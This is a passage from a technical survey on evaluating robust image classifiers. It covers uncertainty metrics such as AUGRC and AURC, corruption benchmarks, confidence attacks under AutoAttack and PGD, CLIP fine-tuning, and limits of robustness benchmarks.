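TRADES and IKL-AT have almost the same clean accuracy as AT, so their worse AUGRC comes from ranking. EV-AT's AUGRC is 0.59 points better than AT's, mostly because EV-AT makes fewer errors. About 0.41 of those points come from the term that would remain even with a perfect ranking. EV-AT's implied AUROC is no better than AT's, and the one-point difference means little because AT's scores vary a lot between seeds (its AUGRC has a standard deviation of 0.45). On clean images with this pipeline, the data therefore don't show that EV-AT separates errors from correct predictions better than AT does.

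### Why AUROC alone misleads

Reporting AUROC for misclassification detection without accuracy is a problem because each network makes its own errors and therefore has a different detection task. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that these AUROCs aren't directly comparable between models.

Suppose the ten-image network now gets image 10 right, still with a confidence of 0.55, and nothing else changes. This removes the error that was easiest to detect and leaves the two harder ones, with confidences of 0.92 and 0.70. AUROC falls from 76% to 56%, although the new network is at least as good at every threshold. AUGRC improves from 0.095 to 0.090.

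A network with a higher AUROC can still let through more errors if its accuracy is lower. A network with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 90% has an AUGRC of 0.036. One with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 85% has an AUGRC of 0.008, so it lets through less than a quarter as many errors, averaged over thresholds. The results table should include AUROC and accuracy to help explain AUGRC, but AUROC shouldn't decide the ranking when accuracies differ.

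### The case for AUGRC over AURC

Traub and colleagues object to AURC because its steep weights can make it improve when both accuracy and AUROC get worse. The table compares two rankings of ten predictions. Each ranking has two errors, and position 1 is the most confident prediction.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 1 and 10 | 4 and 6 |
| AUROC | 50% | 44% |
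| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.174 |
| Errors among the top three | 1 | 0 |
| Errors among the top seven | 1 | 2 |

AURC strongly prefers B because A's most confident prediction is wrong. AUGRC prefers A, which has fewer badly ordered pairs.

The same thing happened with real networks on CIFAR-10, where one of Traub and colleagues' systems had higher accuracy and higher AUROC than another but a worse AURC. Four of the first system's 446 errors, all made with very high confidence, account for the peaks in its selective risk up to about 27% coverage. Many of both systems' most confident errors were on images that turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC can therefore severely penalise a network for correctly classifying a mislabelled image.

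To see how often the choice of metric matters, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 uncertainty scores on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. When they resampled the test sets 500 times, the rankings under each metric were mostly stable, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes.

They assume that all badly ordered pairs should count equally, but a hospital that accepts only the most confident 30% of predictions would be right to choose B. AURC suits such a user because it gives more weight to low coverage, but that also makes its value depend on very few images.

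Zhou and colleagues kept AURC and treated it as a statistical quantity to estimate. They showed that the usual estimate is biased on finite samples but converges to the true value as the sample grows, which addresses a worry about small test sets. They mention Traub and colleagues' criticism without rebutting it, and they give a formula for the weights that makes the objection easier to see. Rabanser and Papernot also stayed with the older family of metrics in 2025, reporting excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking from the measured AURC and equals the selective-classification gap averaged over all coverages. Subtracting the optimum doesn't change the steep weights, and several studies have found that excess AURC still depends on accuracy.

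AUGRC is the better main metric for a benchmark that isn't designed for a particular user. The benchmark should also report the full curve because, as A and B show, a single area can't identify the right system for every user.

### Coverage at a fixed risk

Many users start with a limit on errors, for example 5% among accepted predictions. Coverage at fixed risk is the largest share of images a system can accept within that limit. A system with accuracy $a$ and a perfect ranking can accept at most $a/(1-r)$ of the images at a risk of $r$, or all of them if that exceeds one. For the AT network on clean images, this maximum is $0.8511/0.95 = 90\%$.

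Two implementations of this definition can give different results, because selective risk can rise and then fall again as coverage grows. With a limit of 15%, the ten-image network can accept its top three predictions without error. The fourth is wrong and raises the risk to 25%, but the risk falls to 14% by the seventh. Code that searches for the largest permitted coverage returns 70%, while code that stops at the first violation returns 30%. The paper has to state which method it used.

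Choosing the threshold on the test set also gives an optimistic result, since a deployed system has to fix it beforehand. It is fairer to set the threshold on validation images and then report both coverage and risk on the test images. The test risk may be somewhat above the limit, and readers should be able to see by how much.

### Scores for common corruptions

Instead of mean accuracy on corrupted images, ImageNet papers often report the mean corruption error, or mCE, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C. For each corruption type $c$, it divides the network's error, summed over the five severities $s$, by that of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. It then averages over the 15 types:

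$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c} \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Mean corruption error divides a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, then averages the results as a percentage. Lower is better, and a network as bad as AlexNet scores 100. The division stops hard corruptions from dominating the average, but it can reverse how two networks rank by average raw error.

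| | Error on noise | Error on brightness | Mean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60% | 36% | 52.0% | 63.3 |
| Network B | 69% | 28% | 51.5% | 61.7 |

A has the higher mean accuracy, but B has the better mCE because mCE weights a point of error on brightness one and a half times as heavily as a point on noise.

Hesse and colleagues use a third score, the mean accuracy on corrupted images divided by the accuracy on clean ones. It measures the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps, so a network can score well because its clean accuracy is low. In the results of Sournac and colleagues, AT with AugMix keeps 92.3% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while TRADES-EMFF with AutoAugment keeps 91.5%. But TRADES-EMFF classifies 81.4% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 76.9% for AT. For CIFAR benchmarks, mean accuracy next to clean accuracy is the clearest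 choice. On ImageNet-C, a paper can add mCE so that readers can compare its results with older ones.

### One uncertainty score for every method

The selective metrics evaluate a network together with its uncertainty score, and changing only the score can change the result substantially. On photographs from wildlife cameras, Traub and colleagues got an AUGRC (times 1,000) of 48.0 when they ranked predictions by maximum softmax probability and 60.3 when they ranked them by the largest logit. The networks were trained in the same way, and the predicted labels are the same with either score. If a comparison used softmax probability for a new training objective and the largest logit for its baseline, this difference in scores would make the new objective look 20% better even if it had no effect.

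The main table should use one score for every method, computed from the class probabilities, with the same policy on temperature. Sournac and colleagues use predictive entropy, which they compute for EV-AT from the mean of its distribution over class probabilities. EV-AT also provides a total amount of evidence, which a softmax network lacks. If the table used that total for EV-AT and entropy for the other methods, readers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the objective or the score.

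Some methods come with their own score, and forbidding it would hide part of what they offer. A second table can report each method with its best score, chosen on validation images from a list fixed in advance. Every baseline must also be allowed the scores that work for it, including normalised logits, which greatly helped the networks trained with label smoothing. If a score needs several passes through the network, as averaging over random dropout does, the table should state how many. If a method leads only in the second table, the claim should be about the combination of objective and score.

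## Measuring uncertainty under attack

An evaluator can compute AUROC, AUGRC and calibration error on attacked images just as on clean ones. However, the attack that lowers accuracy most can be an easy test of uncertainty. AutoAttack, for example, searches only for errors and isn't designed to make wrong predictions confident or right ones doubtful.

### The images that AutoAttack returns

AutoAttack's standard code starts from a copy of the clean test images. When one of the four attacks causes an error, the code overwrites the clean image in the copy with the attacked one and leaves that image alone from then on. The final copy contains:

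- clean images that the network misclassified from the start, which the code never attacks;
- perturbed images that now cause an error, each from the first attack that succeeded;
- clean images that survived all four attacks, even if those attacks lowered the network's confidence a great deal.

This doesn't affect robust accuracy, because an image that survives the attack counts as correct either way. It does affect the measured confidence, because correct predictions keep the confidence they had without an attack. Each cell in the invented example below gives the network's confidence and whether its prediction is correct.

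| Image | Clean | Returned by AutoAttack | Perturbed in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, right | 0.95, right | 0.75, right |
| 2 | 0.85, right | 0.85, right | 0.55, right |
| 3 | 0.80, right | 0.70, wrong | 0.70, wrong |
| 4 | 0.50, wrong | 0.50, wrong | 0.60, wrong |

Accuracy is 50% in the last two columns. On the images that AutoAttack returns, both correct predictions have higher confidence than both errors, so AUROC is 100% and AUGRC (multiplied by 100 here and below) is 12.5. When every image is perturbed, AUROC is 50% and AUGRC is 25, the same as for a random ranking.

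The set of images AutoAttack returns matches what one possible attacker would produce, who tampers only with images the classifier can be made to misclassify. But that attacker would also want the errors to be confident, and AutoAttack keeps the error from the first attack that works, regardless of its confidence.

### AutoAttack and PGD on the same networks

Sournac and colleagues tested the same networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, so their results show how much the choice of attack matters. Both examples below use WideResNet-34-10.

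| Training | Attack | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-100, AutoAugment | none | 64.3% | 75.2% | 12.06 |
| | AutoAttack | 27.5% | 94.3% | 27.41 |
| | PGD-20 | 32.6% | 77.1% | 27.72 |
| AT, CIFAR-10, Cutout | none | 84.4% | 85.8% | 3.09 |
| | AutoAttack | 52.1% | 97.1% | 12.20 |
| | PGD-100 | 55.3% | 77.7% | 15.54 |

AutoAttack lowers accuracy more in both cases, but AUGRC is worse under PGD. AUROC is also higher under AutoAttack than on clean images for every baseline in the benchmark. Taken literally, these AUROC scores would mean that an attack makes networks much better at recognising their own errors.

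The most extreme case is a variant of EV-AT trained without its robustness term. Under AutoAttack, it classifies only 0.96% of images correctly, yet its AUROC rises to 90.6%, from 67.5% on clean images.

The choice of attack also affects the ranking. With Cutout on CIFAR-10, AT has the third-best AUGRC of the six baselines under AutoAttack and the fifth-best under PGD-100. Its 0.26 lead over TRADES under AutoAttack could be seed noise, but under PGD-100 it trails TRADES by 0.40, nearly four times the standard error.

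Clean survivors would explain this pattern, but that is an inference unless the benchmark's public code confirms that it scored the images AutoAttack returns. The additional errors that AutoAttack finds can't explain the pattern alone. If AT's confidences were the same under both attacks and AutoAttack only turned another 3.2% of the images into errors, AUROC could rise from 77.7% to about 84% at most, even if those images had been the least confident correct predictions. The rest of the rise to 97.1% must come from different confidences. Clean survivors would have higher confidence than perturbed ones, but AutoAttack's errors could also be less confident than PGD's. Separate confidence histograms for correct predictions and errors would show how much each contributes.

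### How little of AUGRC comes from the ranking

Recall that AUGRC is the sum of a part that even a perfect ranking would leave, $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$, and a part due to ranking, $(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a)$, where $a$ is accuracy. For AT with the Basic pipeline on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.5163 and AUROC is 0.9749, so

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \underbrace{0.1170}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{0.0063}_{\text{ranking}} \approx 0.123.$$

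About 95% of the value comes from the accuracy term. An AUGRC measured this way is almost a restatement of robust accuracy and contains little information about the network's confidence. The same calculation for TRADES, and for both methods under PGD-100, gives:

| Method | Attack | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy part | Ranking part | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | AutoAttack | 51.6% | 97.5% | 11.70 | 0.63 | 12.32 |
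| TRADES | AutoAttack | 52.9% | 93.0% | 11.08 | 1.74 | 12.82 |
| AT | PGD-100 | 54.4% | 77.7% | 10.39 | 5.53 | 15.92 |
| TRADES | PGD-100 | 55.9% | 77.7% | 9.74 | 5.50 | 15.24 |

Under AutoAttack, as noted earlier, TRADES makes fewer errors than AT but seems to rank them worse. Under PGD-100, the two methods rank errors equally well, and TRADES has the better AUGRC because it is more accurate. Each AUGRC gap is about three times its standard error, so this reversal is unlikely to be noise. The reversal is also consistent with the clean-survivor explanation, because AT ranks errors better than TRADES on clean images, and an evaluation that uses clean survivors would carry part of that advantage into the "attacked" score.

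Sournac and colleagues conclude that several methods improve robust accuracy but rank errors worse under attack. Their PGD results support this less well. With Basic and with Cutout, the six CIFAR-10 baselines fall in the same order on AUGRC as on accuracy under PGD-100. The two orders do differ with AutoAugment under PGD-20, but there it is AT that has higher accuracy than TRADES (59.4% against 57.4%) and worse AUGRC (15.51 against 14.99).

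Other findings hold up better. IKL-AT leads TRADES with Basic but trails it with Cutout, and this remains true when PGD-100 replaces AutoAttack in the averaged AUGRC. The lead with Basic is then 0.98, but the deficit with Cutout shrinks from 0.54 to 0.16.

EV-AT also leads under PGD-100, but part of its lead depends on its uncertainty score. With Cutout, its AUGRC is 12.77 in the main PGD-100 results and 13.14 in a separate test where every method uses predictive entropy. The best baseline, TRADES-AWP, scores 13.41 in both, so EV-AT's lead falls from 0.64 to 0.27 when every method uses entropy. The main results apparently used a different score for EV-AT, although the paper defines its uncertainty score as entropy.

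PGD isn't always the harder test. For TRADES-AWP on CIFAR-100 with AutoAugment and the large network, AUGRC is 26.40 under AutoAttack and 26.10 under PGD-20, because AutoAttack causes many more errors (accuracy is 29.5%, against 35.9% under PGD-20).

### Attacks that aim at confidence

PGD changes confidence only as a side effect of raising the classification loss. On an image that stays correctly classified, it lowers the probability of the true class, which is also the network's confidence. On an image that is already misclassified, lowering the true class's probability further often makes a wrong class more probable. Both changes make confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, and an uncertainty attack optimizes for them directly.

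According to Ledda and colleagues, the first such attack came from Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. It lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of errors, without changing any predicted label. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $p_{\hat y}$ its probability, the attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \gamma\, p_{\hat y}(x+\delta) \quad \text{while } \hat y \text{ remains the predicted class,}$$

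with $\gamma = 1$ for correct predictions and $\gamma = -1$ for errors. In the four-image example, suppose this attack lowers the three correct predictions on clean images to 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, and raises the error from 0.50 to 0.80. Accuracy stays at 75%, but AUROC falls from 100% to zero. A test of robust accuracy would find nothing wrong.

This attacker has to know which predictions are right. The over-confidence and under-confidence attacks of Ledda and colleagues don't need the true labels, because they push every image in the same direction. The over-confidence attack minimises

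$$L_{\text{over}} = -\log p_{\hat y}(x+\delta),$$

where $\hat y$ is the class predicted before the attack. This loss reaches zero when that class has a probability of one. The under-confidence attack uses the cross-entropy to a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$L_{\text{under}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} \log p_c(x+\delta).$$

For the earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1, the over-confidence loss is 0.17 and the under-confidence loss is 1.84. The lowest possible under-confidence loss with three classes is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, when all three are equally probable.

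The under-confidence formula doesn't constrain the predicted label, so a perturbation that makes the class probabilities more equal can also change the label. To test confidence at fixed accuracy, an evaluator has to reject perturbations that do this, as Galil and El-Yaniv do.

Ledda and colleagues summarise both directions with the uncertainty span, which is the entropy after the under-confidence attack minus the entropy after the over-confidence attack, averaged over the test images. The largest possible span is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for CIFAR-10 and $\log 1000 \approx 6.91$ for ImageNet, so spans from the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

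### Does adversarial training protect confidence?

Ledda and colleagues argue that it does, and that networks may not need a special defence against uncertainty attacks. Their theory covers two classes, A and B. Let $z$ be the true probability of A for a given image. With unlimited data, ordinary training leads the network to output $z$. Now suppose an attacker can shift the output by up to $\beta$ in either direction. Adversarial training then chooses the output $\alpha$ for the clean image that minimises

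$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$. For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the network outputs 0.82 instead of 0.9, so it is underconfident.

They conclude that an over-confidence attack has to lower entropy further because it starts from a higher value. They also conclude that an under-confidence attack has to reach the class boundary to maximize entropy, and that adversarial training makes this boundary harder to reach.

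The step from two classes to ten is weak, though. An image on the boundary between cat and dog, with a probability of 0.5 for each, has an entropy of 0.69, far below the maximum of 2.30. Preventing label changes therefore doesn't limit entropy in the same way with more classes. The theorem also compares the two networks' outputs on clean images, and an over-confidence attack can lower entropy further when it starts higher.

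Their experiment tests 15 CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet networks from RobustBench on 8,000 images per dataset. PGD minimises the two losses over 150 steps, within the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit for each dataset. On clean images, average confidence was below accuracy for 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and seven of the eight ImageNet ones, as the theory predicts. The over-confidence attack made average confidence exceed accuracy in only five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet ones.

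An over-confidence attack can improve the calibration score of an underconfident network. The ImageNet network Swin-B started with an average confidence 19 points below its accuracy, and the attack reduced the difference to one point. Differences of opposite sign can cancel in such an average, but ordinary ECE can also fall when an attack raises an underconfident network's confidence. An evaluator who tests only attacks that raise confidence, or only attacks that lower it, may therefore miss the one that worsens calibration.

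The average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 among 14 of the CIFAR-10 networks, or 15% to 40% of the maximum. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have smaller spans, but the rank correlation of 0.44 isn't significant with 14 networks. The network with the smallest span was a ResNet-18 that ranked 13th of 15 on robust accuracy. On clean images, its average confidence was 39 points below its accuracy. A network that gave the same probabilities for every image would have a span of zero, so a small span is a good sign only if AUROC or AUGRC is also good.

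The remaining CIFAR-10 network has an even smaller span, 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues mark this result as unreliable. The network is of a type known to mask its gradients, which can hide weaknesses in its confidence as well as errors. Its best known robust accuracy comes from an attack transferred from another network.

Results on clean images can be a poor guide to results under attack. In another test, Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes and measured how well entropy separated the two groups. They then attacked only the unfamiliar images, to make the networks more confident about them. Of six WideResNets, the one with the best AUROC before the attack (84.0%) had by far the worst after it (34.8%). After the attack, it was more confident about most unfamiliar images than about most familiar ones. The other five fell from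 82–84% to 64–68%.

The experiment has no undefended network as a control, so it can't measure how much of the protection comes from adversarial training. The evidence for this is indirect. In earlier work by the same group, even small perturbations could make an undefended network more certain about unfamiliar images than about any familiar one. The paired comparison by Grabinski and colleagues has a control group but used ordinary attacks. The 23 networks also differ in architecture, training data and objective, so their spans don't show which objective protects confidence best. Adversarial training probably helps, but the spans of robust networks differ almost threefold, which is a good reason to test each one.

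EV-AT is an obvious candidate for such a test. Its training attack targets the outputs that determine both its prediction and its uncertainty, but Sournac and colleagues evaluated it with AutoAttack and PGD, which target the label. When they replaced the training attack with an ordinary classification attack in one comparison with AugMix, AUGRC averaged over clean images and AutoAttack improved slightly, from 6.67 to 6.38. Evaluating EV-AT with over-confidence and under-confidence attacks could show whether its training attack has a benefit that can't be measured with AutoAttack and PGD.

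### A protocol for attacked uncertainty

1. State what the attacker wants and knows. The aim may be to get errors accepted, to get correct predictions rejected, or both. An attacker who knows the true labels can treat correct predictions and errors differently.

2. Perturb every test image, including those that the network misclassifies without an attack and those whose label never changes. For each image, keep the perturbation that serves the stated aim best. With AutoAttack, this means changing the code so that it doesn't stop at the first error or return clean survivors. Survivors already go through all four attacks, so the change roughly doubles the cost for a network with a robust accuracy of about 50%.

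3. Attack the uncertainty score that the results table uses. If the table ranks predictions by entropy, the attack should raise or lower entropy. A method with its own score needs an attack on that score as well.

4. Check for masked gradients. A span close to zero is a warning sign unless a black-box or transferred attack gives a similar result.

5. Fix the temperature and the rejection threshold on clean validation images. A deployed system doesn't know which images an attacker has altered, so refitting either of them on attacked images would give the defence information it won't have.

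6. Choose the hardest attack separately for each metric, and name it next to the score. The table below gives the target for each image.

| Metric | Hardest case for the network |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Any error |
| AUGRC | The most confident error; if there is none, the least confident correct prediction |
| AUROC at fixed accuracy | Lower confidence on correct predictions and higher confidence on errors, with no change of label |
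| ECE | Run the over-confidence and under-confidence attacks and report the larger error |
| Coverage at a fixed threshold | The least confident prediction, whether right or wrong |
| Errors accepted at a fixed threshold | An error with confidence above the threshold |

The rule for AUGRC works because replacing a correct prediction with an error on the same image never improves AUGRC, whatever the two confidences are. The same replacement can improve AUROC, as the ten-image example showed, so the AUROC row keeps the labels fixed.

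These scores don't describe a single attacker, since the perturbation that is worst for coverage may be harmless for ECE. Each score, like robust accuracy, only estimates the worst case. When a published benchmark reports only AutoAttack and PGD, the higher of the two AUGRC values is safer to quote. For AT with Basic on CIFAR-10, that is 15.92 rather than 12.32.

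## What a controlled benchmark cannot show

Even if a team matches the networks, tunes every method equally and attacks both accuracy and confidence properly, its results only show which of the tested objectives is best for small photographs, mid-sized networks and one type of attacker. Users often want a broader answer, which the team can't get by running the same experiment more carefully.

### From CIFAR to pretrained models

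Many people now start from a large pretrained model instead of training a classifier from scratch. One such model, the vision-language model CLIP, was trained on web images and their captions to give matching images and texts similar internal representations. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

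*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on 16 datasets with perturbations of up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Average accuracy fell from 64.5% on clean images to 0.5% under AutoAttack in one of the paper's tables and 5.6% in another. The attacks also often reduced CLIP's uncertainty, so a confidence threshold would accept many of the errors.

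They then compared several objectives for adversarially fine-tuning the part of CLIP that processes images. The scores are averages over the 16 datasets.

| Fine-tuning objective | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss on attacked images | 43.8% | 29.9% | 28.7% |
| The same, plus a penalty on differences between clean and attacked predictions | 45.0% | 30.1% | 29.1% |
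| PMG-AFT, an earlier method | 53.7% | 31.6% | 17.9% |
| UCAT, their own method | 54.2% | 32.2% | 30.6% |

The penalty in the second row resembles the one in TRADES and adds only 0.4 points of robust accuracy. UCAT also compares the total evidence behind the clean and attacked predictions. UCAT's main benefit over the first row is 10 points of clean accuracy, because it helps preserve abilities CLIP already had that fine-tuning can destroy. A model trained from scratch has no such abilities to preserve, so a CIFAR benchmark can't measure this benefit. UCAT's advantage also depends on the kind of image. On satellite images, its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for the plain classification loss.

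Calibration may not carry over either. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 vision-language models with ordinary classifiers built on the same kinds of network. On images from other domains, the vision-language models kept all of their accuracy, while the ordinary classifiers kept 56% of theirs. But the vision-language models' calibration error was almost eight times as high (0.0337 against 0.0044).

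More data and larger networks affect robustness differently. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered the test pictures with masks, pasted objects, corruptions and changes of style, and measured the share of correct predictions that became wrong. This share fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so even the 3.2 points may partly reflect size. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that models pretrained on the largest datasets were the least robust after ordinary fine-tuning.

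The best reply is to measure how each objective scales. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this for TRADES. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a curve to the loss. With perfect synthetic images, it has the form

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

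where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs.

A benchmark could fit such a curve for each objective. In an invented example with a fixed network and $D$ in millions of images, the first objective has a robust error of $30 + 10\,D^{-0.3}$ per cent and the second $28 + 13\,D^{-0.3}$. The first objective's error is one point lower at a million images, the two are equal at about 3.9 million, and the second's is 1.2 points lower at 100 million. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 training runs to fit their basic curve. Seven objectives would need 280 runs, fewer than the 336 in the design by Sournac and colleagues, but the largest runs would need far more compute. The curves would still be of little use for predicting the results of fine-tuning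 CLIP, which is a different procedure.

### Corruptions that are no longer new

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to models trained on LAION, a huge collection of web images. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and easily found blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with the corruptions.

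Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that rarely occur on the web:

- a mosaic of other pictures with similar colours
- horizontal glitches that shift parts of the image
- bent vertical line segments
- overlapping geometric shapes
- stickers cut from other images
- a checkerboard of light and dark squares

Each has five strengths. The test covers 16 broad classes with 273 photographs each, which makes 131,040 distorted images.

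To check that the distortions are less familiar, Li and colleagues measured the distance between image collections in a neural network's feature space. The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also cite the lower accuracy of 58 models on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because the test is hard by design. They set the highest strengths so that either people or a standard transformer would do no better than chance.

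The distortions could also have destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To rule this out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large transformer on distorted training images. Its average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the images remain recognisable. The same experiment shows how quickly LAION-C would lose its novelty if people trained on it.

In a laboratory test with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. This is good evidence that web-trained models can handle some damage they are unlikely to have seen. But the models and the people often failed on different images, so similar accuracy doesn't mean they recognise objects in the same way.

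The objection to ImageNet-C doesn't apply to a network trained only on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation, because that network hasn't seen the noise and blur in CIFAR-10-C. The objection matters little to someone whose camera produces blurred pictures, because a model that can handle blur is useful however it learned to do so. Researchers who benchmark web-trained models need LAION-C or a similar test only if they claim that the models can handle unexpected corruptions.

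Objects outside the classifier's list of classes are another kind of novelty. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, argues for testing clean, corrupted, attacked and unknown-class images together, since improving one kind of robustness can harm another. He also points out that the usual metrics for rejecting unknown classes don't measure whether accepted images are labelled correctly, so a classifier that rejected every unknown object but labelled the rest at random would get a perfect score. Adding unknown classes to a controlled benchmark requires a rejection rule that stays the same for all images, but no new training.

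### Attackers who ignore the limit

Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter has little reason to keep every pixel within eight levels of its original value, and may find it easier to rotate the picture or cover part of it. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. Besides attacks limited by the usual norms, it included attacks that changed colours, moved pixels slightly, distorted the image elastically, or altered its JPEG compression.

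Since some attacks are harder to resist than others, Dai and colleagues compare each model with a ResNet-18 trained specifically against the attack in question:

$$\text{competitiveness ratio} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of the model}}{\text{accuracy of the specialised ResNet-18}}$$

If a model keeps 45% accuracy under an attack and the specialised network keeps 60%, the model's ratio is 75. The best model had an average ratio of 67.8 over all the attacks. When Dai and colleagues scored each model by its worst attack instead, the highest ratio was 3.3. Every model did worse than random guessing under at least one attack.

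Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, also reports a large gap, 23.5 points, between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models.

Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. Shifting a sharp black edge by one pixel can change a pixel's value by 255 levels, so training within the $\ell_\infty$ ball doesn't cover such shifts. Some familiar training advice also failed. With one kind of adversarial training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Training on a million synthetic images improved the average but not the worst case.

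The worst-case score depends heavily on which attacks are included. Longer training lowered the score, but when Dai and colleagues looked at each attack type separately, the worst ratio rose for every type except elastic distortion. Without elastic distortion, they would have reached the opposite conclusion about longer training.

Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small perturbations is necessary but not sufficient. They add that it is useful outside security, for example in transfer learning and in making networks easier to interpret. Such robustness is necessary against an attacker who can edit the image file, but less clearly so against one who can only put a sticker on a road sign, because the camera may not reproduce tiny changes to single pixels.

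Zimmerli and colleagues found that protection can be narrow even within one type of attack. They overlaid pictures with coloured geometric masks, and six human volunteers still averaged above 93% accuracy at every mask strength. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on masked images handled masks of other shapes but not masks in new colours. A designer can look for similar gaps by testing the leading methods against one attack that moves pixels and one that changes colours.

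### When the attack changes what people see

Robust accuracy treats the original label as correct for every perturbed image the attack is allowed to produce. If a perturbation within 8/255 turns a picture of a horse into something people see as a dog, the benchmark still counts "dog" as an error. A classifier that labels images as people do would then score below 100%.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best network, the current RobustBench leader. Three people and GPT-4 labelled each image. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Of the images, 727 were invalid, and for 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

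The people got about 64% of the 2,629 images right. Assuming they would have got every other attacked image right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%. The fitted curve for TRADES also levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. This agreement is suggestive, but the curve extends far beyond any network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained.

The 90% ceiling is a rough estimate. It comes from three people, all members of the research team, and no larger study appears to have revised it. They also mislabelled some of the clean images. Those errors would account for roughly three or four of the 9.5 points they lost, so the attack doesn't explain the whole gap.

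*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports an anecdote that supports the same conclusion. Fort showed a lecture audience two pictures altered by attacks within 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most people saw a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, as the network did. Because the two examples were hand-picked, they don't show how often this happens.

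Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which raises the leading network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. But this would favour their own network, since it had misclassified all of them. Another network that scored 73.7% on the full set but got 200 of the 727 right would rise only to 77.3%. It would be fairer to have people check the errors of every compared network and remove the same images for all of them.

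If the best method on a benchmark scores below 60%, it is still far from the ceiling. The ceiling may matter more as networks improve, because attacks on robust networks are more likely to change what people see.

Robust networks can also disagree with people about ordinary objects. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as a lion and a golden retriever. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each classifier's labels matched people's answers only 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures made with it.

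Two classifiers that always disagree must average 50% agreement with people between them, so this result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that had no part in creating the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81% of the time. High robust accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a classifier categorizes images as people do.

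### Methods that the rules exclude

RobustBench excludes randomised defences and those that run an optimisation at prediction time, so its ranking can't show whether such methods are better. Croce and colleagues promise to relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists. Later results support their caution. According to Talluri, defences that try to clean an image with a diffusion model lost their apparent robustness when attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. Taking a majority vote over several runs didn't prevent this.

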